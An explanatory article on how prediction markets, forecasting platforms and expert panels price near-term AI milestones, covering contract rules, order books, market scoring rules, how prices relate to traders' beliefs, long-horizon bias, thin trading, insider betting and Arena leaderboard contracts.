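# Prediction Markets and Expert Forecasts of Near-Term AI Milestones, and How to Tell Whether a View Is Consensus

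## What the forecasts are and what consensus can mean

Forecasts about artificial intelligence often take the form of a single number. On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum, usually one dollar, if a stated event happens. Readers commonly take a price of 30 cents to mean a 30% chance. Forecasting platforms collect probabilities from their users and score them, without any trading. Surveys and expert panels gather answers from specialists and usually publish the median. News reports present all of these numbers as what "people expect" of AI, whether the subject is a benchmark score, a model release, a solved mathematical problem or a crash in AI stocks. But the numbers come from different people working under different rules, and a figure can be widely repeated even when hardly anyone holds the view it seems to express.

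### A 6% chance that the bubble bursts

On 10 October 2026 Polymarket, a large real-money prediction market, posted on X that there was a 6% chance of the "AI bubble" bursting by the end of the year. The same day, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year* (2026) described this as "real money" pricing a 94% chance that the AI trade, the long run of gains in AI-related stocks, would hold through December. The financial news site said that anyone waiting for a sell-off was therefore betting against the crowd. It took the number seriously because traders had money at risk, and said such odds tend to be a better guide than pundits' feelings.

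The word "bubble" appears only in the contract's title. Under the rules on Polymarket's *AI bubble burst by...?*, the contract pays if the AI industry has a "downturn", which means at least three of these six events:

- Nvidia's stock closes 50% below its all-time high.
- SOXX, a fund that holds semiconductor stocks, closes 40% below its all-time high.
- OpenAI or Anthropic declares bankruptcy.
- Another company acquires OpenAI.
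- The rental price of the H100, an Nvidia AI chip, stays at $1.00 or lower for five days running.
- One of five hardware suppliers (TSMC, ASML, Broadcom, Arista or Super Micro) closes 50% below its all-time high.

The three events must also occur "within 90 days of this market's specified timeframe", but it is hard to tell whether this means close to each other or only close to the deadline. ClearMarket's *AI bubble burst in 2026?*, an entry in an online catalogue of contracts, gives the rules a C for clarity because they name several sources of evidence but no way to settle conflicts between them.

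So the 94% was the price of a bet that fewer than three of the six events would happen, which is a much weaker claim than that the AI trade would hold. Nvidia and the Nasdaq index had both peaked on 6 October, four days before the post. Richter (2026), in *Fear Erupts, AI Stocks Tank, but so Do Gold, Silver, Cryptos*, reported that by the close on 20 November Nvidia had fallen 47% from its high, Broadcom 37%, TSMC 35% and the Nasdaq 18.4%. The AI trade had not held, but none of those three companies had fallen the 50% that the contract requires. A column of 1 December, *Is the AI bubble deflating, or bursting?* (2026), put the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index 45% below its peak, which would satisfy the SOXX condition if the fund fell as far as the index. That would be only one of the three events needed, so a trader could lose nearly half the value of an Nvidia holding and still have a good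 chance of collecting on "No".

The argument from money at risk depends on how much money was at risk. By August 2026 traders had exchanged $2.34 million on the December deadline, but volume counts every trade, including repeated trades with the same money. CryptoSlate's *AI bubble burst in 2026?* (2026) listed $2.29 million of volume in mid-June, open interest (the value of contracts still outstanding) of about $85,000, and 235 traders. That is roughly $27 of past trading for each dollar still at stake, and an average of about $360 at stake per trader. Trading was also slow, with volume growing by only about $50,000 between mid-June and August. Accrue's *AI bubble burst in 2026?* listed a best offer to buy at 20.3 cents and a best offer to sell at 24.7 cents in early June. The displayed 22.5% was the midpoint between them, and the last trade was at 20.2 cents.

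ClearMarket showed a 21.2% chance of a downturn on 3 June, with 211 days to run, and Polymarket's October post gave 6% with 82 days left. The passage of time could explain most of that drop, even if traders had not become more confident in AI, because a contract with a deadline gets cheaper as the days run out and nothing happens. If the daily chance of a downturn had stayed at the level implied by the June price, the chance over the last 82 days would be 1 − (1 − 0.212)^(82/211), or about 9%. This estimate is crude, since stock falls build on one another and do not arrive at a constant rate.

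A reader on 10 October could infer from the price of around 6 cents that no trader with spare cash saw enough profit in this contract to move its price. The price did not show how many people held that view, whether any of them knew much about semiconductors, or what they thought of an ordinary sell-off.

### Who makes the forecasts, and what they gain

Polymarket and its main rival Kalshi are real-money markets. Almost anyone who can legally open an account may trade, and no one checks what a trader knows about AI. A trader who buys at 40 cents makes 60 cents, before fees, if the event happens. On the day of the bubble post, Polymarket also advertised a 40% chance that Anthropic would pause AI training by the end of the month, and that contract would have paid a well-placed Anthropic employee and a lucky guesser alike. Traders may also sell before the question closes, so some are forecasting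 the next price and have no settled view of the event. When the wording is disputed, Kalshi has a staff member with good judgment decide whether the event meets the criteria, as Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* explains, while Polymarket has a far more elaborate procedure.

Manifold users receive play money and trade it on questions that other users write. Those who do well gain a bigger balance and a place in the rankings, so traders risk their standing on the site rather than real money. The person who writes a question normally decides how it resolves. One long-running question was whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Many regular users follow AI closely, some of them for a living.

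On Metaculus, volunteers submit forecasts instead of trading. They enter a probability or a range of dates, revise it when they like, and build a public record as questions close. Some tournaments also offer prize money. The site combines all the individual forecasts into a single number, the aggregate. One of its best-known questions is when someone will first announce a "weakly general" AI system, defined by a list of tests.

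In expert panels and surveys, unlike in prediction markets, the organisers choose who answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) puts repeated rounds of questions to computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy specialists. For instance, the institute has asked them how likely AI is to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics. It also asks superforecasters, whom it selects for their measured accuracy, mostly on short-range world events. Respondents know far more about the subject than a typical trader does, but they usually gain much less from a correct answer. When a forecast concerns a date decades ahead, they may never learn how accurate they were.

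### How market prices entered the news

Market prices have spread the furthest of these numbers, and only recently. In November 2025, Google announced that Google Finance would show Kalshi and Polymarket prices when users ask about future events. CNN and CNBC each announced a partnership with Kalshi in December, and Dow Jones, publisher of the *Wall Street Journal*, partnered with Polymarket in January 2026. The platforms' own posts also appear in the news. The page that carried the 6% figure is part of a 24/7 Wall St. series that reprints posts from the Polymarket and Kalshi accounts and adds a line or two of investment commentary.

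The sums bet on prediction markets have grown very large, at least in sport. Fortune put the Kalshi and Polymarket bets on the World Cup final in July 2026 at $5.7 billion, about 2,400 times the total traded by August on the bubble contract's December deadline. Markets on AI questions remain much smaller. In early November, with Anthropic's stock-market listing close, Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* showed $319,365 of trading across seven price bands.

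Thinly traded prices can still make headlines. In November 2026, both Polymarket and Kalshi had contracts on whether Jensen Huang would leave his job as Nvidia's chief executive. Grigera Naón (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang is likely to keep his job for now*, drew on them for a reassuring forecast; the Polymarket contract had attracted nearly $300,000. IBTimes Australia's *Kalshi Traders Give Jensen Huang 33% Chance of Leaving Nvidia CEO Role* was gloomier, citing Kalshi prices of 18% for a departure before January 2027, 33% before July 2027, 43% before January 2028 and 58% before January 2029. Both headlines are defensible because they rest on different deadlines, and a writer who chose the 2029 deadline could have reported that Huang was likely to leave.

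### Calibration and the Brier score

How much to trust such a number depends on its source's track record. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match the frequency of events. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance will happen. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

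Take five invented questions and three forecasters.

| Question | Outcome | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lab releases its next flagship model by June | Yes | 60% | 75% | 100% |
| A model passes 90% on a named benchmark | Yes | 60% | 75% | 100% |
| An AI company lists its shares | Yes | 60% | 75% | 100% |
| A named model tops a public leaderboard | No | 60% | 75% | 100% |
| An AI company declares bankruptcy | No | 60% | 0% | 0% |
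| **Brier score** | | **0.24** | **0.15** | **0.20** |

A's gaps are 0.4 on the three events that happened and 0.6 on the two that did not, so the score is (3 × 0.16 + 2 × 0.36) / 5 = 0.24. A is perfectly calibrated, because three of the five events given a 60% chance happened. But A's forecasts don't help anyone decide which of the five to prepare for, because they are all the same. B is just as well calibrated (three of four at 75%, none of one at 0%) and does separate the bankruptcy from the rest, for a score of (3 × 0.0625 + 0.5625) / 5 = 0.15. C makes the same separation but is overconfident. Its miss on the leaderboard adds a full point before averaging, for a score of 0.20, which is still better than A's even though A is calibrated.

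In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that, in general, the Brier score equals the uncertainty in the questions, plus a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for telling likely events from unlikely ones. Here the uncertainty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, the share of events that happened times the share that did not. A gets no penalty or credit. B gets a credit of 0.09, and C gets the same credit but also a penalty of 0.05.

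The uncertainty term is also why Brier scores from different sets of questions aren't comparable. If only one event in twenty happens, a forecaster who says 5% every time scores 0.0475 without knowing anything about the individual events. A single outcome also gives little evidence about how good the traders are, even when the error is small. If the bubble contract resolves "No", the squared error will be 0.0036 for the October price of 6% and 0.0144 for the August price of 12%.

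News reports often quote a hit rate, which is a cruder measure. Thoelcke (2026), in *Polymarket Traders Missed Nvidia's October Drop. Here's What They Predict for November*, credited traders with calling the direction of Nvidia's stock correctly nearly 79% of the time across hundreds of markets before they missed the October drop. A hit rate gives a correct forecast the same credit whether its probability was 51% or 99%, so it cannot show whether the prices were calibrated. The 1 December column on the AI bubble describes a study that did find a failure of calibration. Academics at Cambridge and London Business School used language models to read almost 800,000 *Economist* articles from over 170 years. On average, the articles implied a 20% chance of a major market collapse within six months, while the actual frequency was about 5.7%.

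### Three things that go by the name of consensus

A well-calibrated forecast may still not reflect a shared belief. In ordinary speech, consensus means that most members of a particular group accept a particular claim. Financial writers also call a market price the consensus, meaning the price at which buying and selling balance. A survey report may use the word for the median, which is the middle of a range of opinions.

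Two people can set a price by betting without agreeing on the probability. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, Remmelt and Marcus describe their bet on a crash by the end of 2026. Remmelt pays $5,000 if there is no crash, and Marcus pays $25,000 if there is one. The odds imply a 5/30, or 16.67%, probability of a crash. If both expect to profit, Remmelt must think a crash is more likely than that and Marcus must think it is less likely, so neither holds the published probability.

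The bettors had to agree on what counts as a "crash", and their definition differs from Polymarket's definition of "burst". Their definition depends on two of three revenue figures, for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia's data-centre business, and not on stock prices. The Cambridge and London study estimated a probability of up to 97% that the US stock market was *in* a bubble at the end of September, which is compatible with a 6% chance of three listed events by New Year's Eve. By December, commentators disagreed about whether the bubble had already burst.

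The three senses of consensus can give different answers to a single, well-defined question. Suppose nine specialists consider whether an AI system will reach some milestone by the end of next year, and their private probabilities are 5, 5, 10, 10, 30, 80, 85, 90 and 95%. The median is 30%, which only one of them believes. They then trade on the question, with the five doubters staking $80 each and the four believers $150 each. Trading balances at 60 cents, where the believers' $600 buys 1,000 "Yes" contracts and the doubters' $400 buys 1,000 "No" contracts at 40 cents. That price implies a probability of 60%, which none of them believes. A newspaper that had only the price would report that the milestone will probably be reached, while one that had only the median would report that it probably won't. In a vote on whether the milestone is more likely than not to be reached, the specialists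 would split five to four against, and one person changing sides would reverse the result.

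## How trades become a price, and what the price says about belief

The nine specialists could arrive at a price that none of them believed because an exchange matches orders to buy and sell rather than collecting probabilities. Readers then interpret the resulting price as a probability. How safely they can do that depends on how the exchange matches orders, how much money the traders have, how much of it they will risk and how long they must wait for the answer.

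### From an order to a payout

Suppose a contract pays $1 if an AI lab releases its next model by the end of March. Ana expects the release and offers 60 cents for a "Yes", while Ben doubts it and offers 40 cents for a "No". Their offers add up to a dollar, so the exchange can match them. On Polymarket, the dollar then becomes a Yes token for Ana and a No token for Ben. The contract has no traded price until that first match. When the question closes, the holder of the winning token collects the dollar and the other token is worth nothing.

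Ana doesn't have to wait for March. If she sells to Carl for 75 cents in February, she makes 15 cents whether or not the lab releases anything, and Carl takes over the bet.

Most offers aren't matched immediately, so they stay in an order book, the list of all open offers. The highest price anyone will pay for a Yes is the bid, the lowest price anyone will accept is the ask, and the gap between them is the spread. A buyer can pay the ask to trade immediately or offer less and wait for a seller. Ben's offer of 40 cents for a No is also an offer to sell a Yes at 60, since either way he bets 40 cents against the release. One book can therefore hold both kinds of order.

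Polymarket normally displays the midpoint, as it did for the bubble contract, but it displays the price of the last trade if the spread is wider than 10 cents. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) reports that Kalshi displays the price of the last trade. The same orders and trades could therefore appear as different percentages on the two sites.

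### Reading the Anthropic contract

On 4 November 2026, Polymarket offered a contract on Anthropic going public at a valuation of $1.50–1.75 trillion. A Yes cost 68.3 cents and a No cost 37.3 cents. These prices can't both be probabilities, because they add up to 105.6 cents. Both are asks, and offering to sell a No at 37.3 cents is equivalent to bidding 62.7 cents for a Yes. The spread between the bid and the ask for a Yes was therefore 5.6 cents, and the midpoint was 65.5 cents, which Polymarket showed as a percentage at the top of the page. Someone who bought a Yes and immediately sold it would have lost 5.6 cents, or about 8% of the purchase price.

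Further down, the same page gave the chance as 68% in its answers to common questions and 62.8% in a market commentary. The 68% is the rounded ask. The 62.8% is close to the bid, though it may be left over from an earlier hour. A journalist could have quoted any of the three figures and cited Polymarket.

The midpoint between the bid and the ask is the best price to read as a probability. The page listed eight outcomes: seven valuation bands and "no IPO". Only one can happen, so their probabilities should add up to 100%. The asks add up to 114 cents, which is 14 points too high if they are read as probabilities. The bids add up to about 88 cents, and the midpoints to about 101.

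The commentary described "trader consensus" around the leading band. That band accounted for only $67,976 of the $319,365 total volume, or less than $900 a day since the market opened on 19 August. Traders had exchanged $127,216, nearly twice as much, on the next band up, which stood at 18%, so heavy volume on an outcome doesn't mean traders favour it.

### A market with a formula on the other side

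An order book needs two people who want opposite sides of a bet at the same time, and an obscure question may not attract them. *Designing Markets for Prediction* (Chen and Pennock, 2010) describes a deeper problem, which is that trading on an order book only moves money from one trader to another. A careful trader should therefore wonder what the person on the other side knows, and a theorem from 1982 shows that perfectly rational traders who want only profit would never trade.

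An automated market maker avoids this by always quoting a price, so that even a single trader can use the market. The best-known design comes from Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*. It starts from a way of paying one expert for one forecast. If the expert gives probability r to the outcome that happens, the payment is

a + b · ln(r)

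where a and b are constants that the sponsor picks. Under this rule the expert expects to earn most by giving an honest probability. Hanson's addition was to let anyone replace the current forecast with a new one. The newcomer receives the payment for the new forecast and pays off the previous forecaster, so each person gains or loses only by the change they made.

Traders see this as buying and selling contracts. Let Y and N be the numbers of Yes and No contracts that traders hold. The cost function gives the total they have paid in, up to a constant:

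C(Y, N) = b · ln(e^(Y/b) + e^(N/b))

A purchase costs the difference between C after the trade and C before it. The price of the next sliver of a Yes contract is the slope of that function:

price of Yes = e^(Y/b) / (e^(Y/b) + e^(N/b))

With b set at $100 and no contracts sold, a Yes contract costs 50 cents. A trader who thinks the chance is 70% buys 84.7 Yes contracts for $51.08, which raises the price to 70 cents. She expects a profit of $8.23. She would expect only $6.07 if she stopped at 60 cents and $5.41 if she continued to 80 cents, so her expected profit is highest when the price matches her belief. A second trader, who thinks the chance is 60%, then brings the price back down to 60 cents.

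| | Price moves | If the event happens | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trader | 50 to 70 cents | +$33.65 | −$51.08 |
| Second trader | 70 to 60 cents | −$15.42 | +$28.77 |
| Sponsor | | −$18.23 | +$22.31 |

The sponsor's result depends only on the first and last prices, however many people trade in between. If the outcomes start at equal prices, the sponsor can lose at most b times the natural logarithm of the number of outcomes, which is $69.31 here. That possible loss gives informed people a reason to trade.

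The final price of 60 cents in this example reflects one person's opinion, and the first trader may still think the probability is 70%. Hanson expects trading to settle when moving the price again would mean taking more risk than anyone wants. He calls the resulting price a consensus estimate, although the traders can still disagree.

The sponsor's choice of b, which Chen and Pennock call more art than science, also affects how far a trade moves the price. With b at $1,000, the first trader's 84.7 contracts would have moved the price only from 50 to about 52 cents. With a very small b, a few dollars would move it most of the way to 0 or 100 cents.

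### What a price reveals about the average belief

In *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, Manski (2005) analyzed a market where traders disagree and are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about expected profit. Each trader spends their whole budget on Yes contracts if they think Yes is underpriced, or on No contracts if they think Yes is overpriced.

Give every trader $1. Let p be the price of a Yes and s the share of traders whose belief is above p. Each of those traders buys 1/p Yes contracts, and each of the others buys 1/(1 − p) No contracts. Every Yes needs a matching No, so

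s / p = (1 − s) / (1 − p)

and therefore s = p. The price equals the share of traders who think the chance is higher than the price. If the Anthropic traders fitted these assumptions, a price of 65.5 cents would mean that 65.5% of them put the chance above 65.5% and the other 34.5% put it below.

That leaves a wide range of possible average beliefs. The average is highest if the believers are all certain of a Yes and the doubters are all just below the price, which gives p × 1 + (1 − p) × p, or 2p − p². It is lowest if the believers are all barely above the price and the doubters all put the chance at zero, which gives p × p, or p². At 65.5 cents, the average belief could be anywhere from 43% to 88%. The range is narrower when the price is near 0 or 100 cents. At the 6-cent price of the AI bubble contract, it runs from 0.4% to 11.6%.

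Traders might learn from the price. Someone who sees a price of 65 cents and lowers their estimate from 90% to 70% will still buy. Manski shows that the price doesn't change as long as no trader's belief crosses it, so beliefs can converge while the price stays steady.

If traders' budgets are unequal and correlated with their beliefs, the same equation holds with dollars in place of people. The nine specialists' price was 60 cents because the believers held 60% of the money, even though they were outnumbered.

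In *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004), the economics blog Marginal Revolution called an early version of Manski's paper a red herring. The blog argued that nobody had claimed a price was the average belief, only that it was a good predictor, and that Manski had not shown that any other way of combining people's information predicts better. That is a fair defence of prices as forecasts, but it doesn't support quoting a price as evidence of what people think, because the blog did not defend the claim that a price measures the average belief.

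### Weighting beliefs by wealth

Few people stake everything they have on one contract, and Manski's wide range depends on traders who do. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replaced them with traders who have logarithmic utility. For such a person, going from $10,000 to $20,000 is worth as much as going from $100,000 to $200,000, and losing everything is infinitely bad. A trader with wealth w and belief q then buys

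w × (q − p) / (p × (1 − p))

Suppose each trader buys Yes contracts if their belief is above the price p and No contracts if it is below, in proportion to their wealth and to the gap between belief and price. Trading balances when traders buy equal numbers of Yes and No contracts, which happens when p is the average of their beliefs weighted by wealth. Gjerstad (2005) reached the same result independently in *Risk Aversion, Beliefs, and Prediction Market Equilibrium*. If wealth is unrelated to belief, the price is the plain average of beliefs.

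In a small market, one rich trader can push the price above 50% even when all the others think the event probably won't happen. If one trader has $100,000 and thinks a milestone has an 80% chance, while nine others have $10,000 each and think it has a 30% chance, the price is the average of their beliefs weighted by money, which is (100,000 × 0.8 + 90,000 × 0.3) / 190,000, or about 56%. At that price, the rich trader puts about $54,000 into Yes, and the other nine put about $4,700 each into No. The unweighted average of the ten beliefs is 35%, and the median is 30%.

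With the same money and beliefs, Manski's risk-neutral traders would produce a price of 100,000/190,000, or 53%. The two theories' prices differ by only three points, and both are about 20 points above the plain average. So for a small AI contract, how money is divided among traders can affect the price more than which theory of risk is right.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz defend the weighting by arguing that a wealth-weighted average may predict better than a plain one if accurate forecasters grow richer over the years. This argument is weaker if the $100,000 came from a salary or an inheritance rather than from forecasting.

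They also modelled traders with other attitudes to risk, assuming that wealth and belief are unrelated. When beliefs spanned about ten percentage points, the price was typically within a point of the average belief. The gap grew with wider disagreement and was consistently largest for Manski's risk-neutral traders. Traders less cautious than those with logarithmic utility pulled prices towards 50 cents, while more cautious ones pushed them towards 0 or a dollar.

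Wolfers and Zitzewitz used the 2004 US presidential election as a real example. On the eve of the vote, a contract on George W. Bush's re-election cost 55 cents, while polls found that about 62% of people thought he was more likely to win than John Kerry. The two figures are compatible because many people could have thought Bush only slightly more likely to win. Wolfers and Zitzewitz tested several distributions of belief that fitted both figures, and the average probability people gave Bush was close to 55% each time.

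This is reassuring for an election in which most people have beliefs near the middle. But they warn that the match may fail when beliefs are very widely spread, especially when people split into two camps. Some AI questions look like that, with one group expecting a breakthrough soon and another not expecting one.

The model also assumes that traders have no other stake in the event. An investor with a large holding of Nvidia shares might buy the AI bubble contract as insurance, and might reasonably pay 10 cents for it while believing that the chance is 5%. In the final version of his paper, Manski accepts the logarithmic result and concludes that a price generally depends on traders' beliefs, budgets and attitudes to risk, which outsiders usually cannot see.

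### Why distant contracts drift

If the payout is years away, a price may not reflect what traders believe, even when they all agree. Suppose every trader thinks a milestone has a 90% chance, the contract pays out in five years, and money earns 4% a year elsewhere. A dollar in five years is worth 1/1.04⁵, or about 82 cents, today. A Yes is worth 90% of that, or 74 cents, and a No is worth 8 cents. Traders won't pay more than that for either one. Since a Yes and a No together cost a dollar, nobody will buy a No until a Yes costs at least 92 cents. At any Yes price from 74 to 92 cents, these traders have no reason to put new money in.

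If the last trade was at 78 cents, the site could show 78% for years. For a trader who could instead earn 10% a year in a stock fund, the range of prices at which neither buying nor selling is worthwhile is even wider, from 56 to 94 cents.

Most of the zone lies on the side nearer to 50 cents. A contract on a milestone that everyone gives a 10% chance could trade anywhere from 8 to 26 cents, so prices on unlikely events are more likely to be too high than too low. Maresca explains the same tendency with a model by the economist Werner Antweiler. When a Yes costs around 20 cents and is 2 cents too cheap, a buyer expects to gain about 11%. When it is 2 cents too expensive, someone betting against it has to put up about 80 cents and expects to gain only 2.5%. People therefore correct prices that are too low more readily than prices that are too high.

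The effect can matter within a single year. The Information reported that prices on Kalshi and Polymarket implied an 11% to 15% chance that OpenAI would announce the following year that it had developed artificial general intelligence, a system as smart as a person. A trader who bets against that at 11% puts up 89 cents for a year to receive $1 if there is no announcement. At 4% interest, that money would otherwise grow to 92.6 cents. A sceptic who thinks the chance is 8% expects to get back 92 cents from the bet, so has no reason to push the price down.

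Both platforms now pay interest on some or all open positions. Kalshi has listed a rate of 3.50% on cash and positions. Polymarket's *What are we doing?* gives a rate of 4.00% in certain markets, with the stated aim of keeping long-term pricing accurate. Both companies can change their rates. When Polymarket started its scheme, the eligible contracts were political and geopolitical, such as the 2028 US presidential election, according to blocmates' *Polymarket Introduces 4% Annualized Yield for Long-Term Market Positions*. The payments could improve the pricing of Polymarket's AI contracts only if those contracts were eligible.

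Maresca tested whether such payments work by simulating 400 markets, each with ten traders running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Each trader had $10,000, received private clues about an event whose true chance was either 5% or 95%, and traded for ten rounds. The event resolved after four days in half of the markets and after two years in the other half, and half of the markets in each group paid interest. Traders could put money they kept out of the market into a safe investment or a riskier one that resembled a stock fund.

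| | Four days, no interest | Two years, no interest | Two years, with interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error of the final price (percentage points) | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| Share of wealth in the market | 74.9% | 16.9% | 61.6% |
| Final spread (cents) | 1.3 | 2.7 | 2.3 |

The long wait added 0.72 points to the error, and interest removed about 83% of that. Antweiler's model, adapted to the experiment, had predicted a bias of about 6 points. In more than 500,000 trades on the former exchange Intrade, Page and Clemen had found biases of 4.7 to 10.9 points when the outcome was more than 100 days away. Maresca suggests that earlier work overstated the problem, partly because distant events are also harder to forecast.

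The experiment isn't much of a guide to the size of the bias among people. The program prompted every trader in every round, so none could ignore a dull five-year contract, as people do. Maresca also left out cautious traders, whom a long wait would be most likely to put off, after they rarely took part in early trials. The fall in participation from 75% to 17% of wealth is more informative, since it happened even among traders chosen for their appetite for risk.

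### Thin trading and attempts to move a price

Interest can't help much if few people care about the question. In Asterisk (2026), the head of an AI forecasting company reported finding dozens of markets tracking AI on Kalshi and Polymarket. Those on which lab would have the top model on a given date had about $25 million in volume. Sports make up roughly 90% of Kalshi's trading. In the analysis, higher volume was associated with greater accuracy only in markets that lasted 90 days or more, about a quarter of the sample. One possible explanation given for the shorter markets is that a few people betting thousands of dollars each can produce a large volume.

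Moving the price in a thin market is cheap. In the example with Hanson's formula, someone who wanted to move the price to 70% when the true chance was 50% would have to stake $51. They would win the bet half the time, so their average loss would be $8.72. If b were a hundred times larger, the average loss would still be only $872, which a company might willingly pay for a favourable headline.

On an order book, someone trying to raise the price has to buy every Yes share offered below the target price. That may take a lot of money in a busy market and very little in a quiet one. Anyone who knows the price is inflated can profit by selling, so the increase lasts only until such a person notices and has the money to trade. However, Maresca cites 2025 work by Rasooly and Rozzi which found that manipulation can stay effective for extended periods and is easier in thinner markets.

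Someone can sometimes move the displayed probability without trading. On the Anthropic contract, the bid was 62.7 cents and the ask 68.3. A small new bid at 68.2 cents would have raised the midpoint from 65.5% to about 68%, and a small offer to sell at 62.8 would have lowered it to about 63%. Either order would have cost nothing until somebody accepted it. A wider spread allows a larger move.

A trader can also mislead others for profit rather than publicity. Chen and Pennock describe traders who push a price the wrong way, wait for others to follow and then trade against them. Hanson's formula doesn't prevent this, because its reward for honesty applies only to people who trade once. Automated traders also place orders, so a sudden price jump may not come from a person.

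### Employees who know the answer

Some people may know a model's release date before a market on it closes. An engineer who knows that a launch is set for Thursday can buy a Yes share for 40 cents on Monday and collect a dollar by the weekend. The Information reported that companies were scrambling to stop employees from using confidential information to bet on prediction markets. Betting on AI outcomes had become very popular, and bets on the latest OpenAI model had reached nearly $10 million. The companies' efforts show that they think employees are tempted to make such bets, but not how many have done so.

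There is a serious argument for letting the engineer trade. Prediction markets are meant to gather what people know, and hardly anyone knows more about a launch than the people preparing it. When they buy, the price rises from 40 cents towards a dollar, and everyone who sees it gets a better estimate of whether the launch will happen. If the company forbids the bet and employees obey, the price reflects only outsiders' guesses.

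The engineer has no reason to hurry, though. Chen and Pennock point out that a trader who alone has some information earns more by revealing it gradually. Buying a little at a time keeps the price low for the next purchase, so the market price can stay wrong for as long as the insider is still buying.

A more serious objection is that the engineer's profit on an order book comes from other traders, who will protect themselves once they suspect they are losing to insiders. Suppose an event has a 50% chance based on public information, and 10% of orders come from insiders who know the outcome. The rest are equally likely to buy or sell Yes. If the event is going to happen, 55% of orders are to buy Yes (10% from insiders and 45% from everyone else). If it isn't, only 45% are. To break even, a trader filling these orders must therefore charge at least 55 cents for a Yes and pay at most 45 cents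 for one.

Insiders have created a 10-cent spread in a market where everyone else agrees on 50%. If 30% of orders came from insiders, the spread would be 30 cents. Ordinary traders pay that cost on every trade, so many of them will bet on something else. An employee with influence over the schedule might even delay a launch to win a bet.

Which effect is larger depends on the contract. When a question closes within days and an insider is already trading, the price probably becomes more accurate. Over months, a market known for insiders may lose the outsiders whose money attracted the insiders. A sponsored market maker reduces this conflict, because a sponsor who wants the information can bear the trading losses. Neither Polymarket's order book nor Kalshi's has such a sponsor built in.

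Insiders also change what can be inferred about agreement from a price. If a contract on an AI model's release jumps from 40 to 90 cents overnight, the new price may be the best available forecast and still reflect the knowledge of a single engineer. Nobody has inside knowledge of whether human-level AI will arrive by 2036, so a jump in the price of that contract is more likely to mean that someone has changed their mind or that a trader with more money has entered the market.

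## What AI milestone questions settle on

Markets and forecasting platforms attach resolution criteria to each question, which are the written rules that decide whether it ends as yes or no, or at what value. A price or a median is a forecast of how those rules will apply, and the question's headline can describe a much bigger event than the rules require. An engineer who knows a launch date can still lose a bet on it if the exchange counts something else as a launch.

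### The "best AI model" contracts

Some of the busiest AI contracts concern which company will have the "best AI model" at the end of a month. Polymarket's contract for December 2025 drew $36.3 million in volume, according to DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026). The winner is the company whose model tops one table on one website at noon Eastern time on the last day of the month.

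The website is Arena, previously known as Chatbot Arena and LMArena. Visitors type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. As the Brazilian news site Lance! explains in *Mercado de previsão sobre quem vai dominar a IA em 2026* (2026), a statistical method called Bradley–Terry, similar to chess ratings, turns those votes into scores. On 24 November 2026 Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the text table with 1,539 points, followed by two more Google models, Argon on 1,528 and Neon on 1,523. On the usual chess-style scale, the share of votes that model A should win against model B is

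1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

With an 11-point lead, Carbon should beat Argon in 51.6% of votes. Voters barely prefer the top model to the runner-up, but only a contract on the top model pays out, at one dollar.

The order also depends on a setting called style control. LMSYS (2024), which started the leaderboard, introduced it to adjust for the length of answers and their use of headings, bold text and lists. With the adjustment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first on hard prompts and Llama-3.1-405B climbed to third. The monthly contracts use the table with style control off, although Arena has left it on by default. In December 2025 Polymarket also offered a version with the setting on (Accrue, *Which company has top AI model end of December?*), so two companies could each have won a "top AI model" contract on the same day. Kalshi uses a different site, LiveBench, for the best coding model.

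Kalshi's *TOPMODEL*, the exchange's terms for its monthly contract, and the December 2026 rules that DeFi Rate describes for Polymarket differ in several ways:

| | Kalshi | Polymarket |
|---|---|---|
| Each contract names | One model | One company |
| Time of check | 10 a.m. ET | Noon ET |
| Ranking used | "Rank (UB)" | "Rank" column |
| Tie-breakers, in order | Higher score, more votes, earlier release | Higher unrounded score, alphabetical order of companies |
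| Provisional "AutoEval" scores | No stated exclusion | Excluded |

Arena ranks models, so Kalshi can settle a contract from a single row of the rankings without checking which company owns the model. This is probably one reason Kalshi usually lists models. With Polymarket's version, traders don't have to guess which of a company's models will rank highest. Neither exchange always follows this pattern. Kalshi has a contract for the end of 2026 that lists brands such as Claude, ChatGPT and Grok, while Accrue's *Best AI model on April 17?* shows Polymarket listing individual models.

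The difference matters when a company's models compete with each other. If Neon overtakes Carbon by 31 December, a Google "Yes" contract on Polymarket still wins but a Carbon "Yes" contract on Kalshi loses. Someone who bought Carbon "Yes" on Kalshi and Google "No" on Polymarket, thinking the two bets offset each other, would lose both.

Kalshi may also not list the winning model. In July, September and October 2026, every model it had listed settled "No", while Polymarket paid out on Anthropic for July and September and on Google for October. Traders exchanged $1.69 million on Kalshi's July contracts, and everyone still holding a "Yes" at the end lost. The prices of Kalshi's listed models can therefore add up to less than 100% even if traders make no mistake, and adding up the prices of the Claude models does not give Anthropic's chance of winning.

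### Ties, and changes to the table

Ties on Arena are more common than the scores suggest, because each score comes with a confidence interval, a range that allows for the limited number of votes. The "UB" in Kalshi's rule stands for upper bound. It refers to an optimistic rank, which LMArena defines as

1 + the number of models whose lower limit is above this model's upper limit

Several models can share first place under this formula. In LMArena's example, four did, one from Google and three from Anthropic. LMArena now gives each model a unique rank by score and shows the uncertainty separately, as a range of possible ranks.

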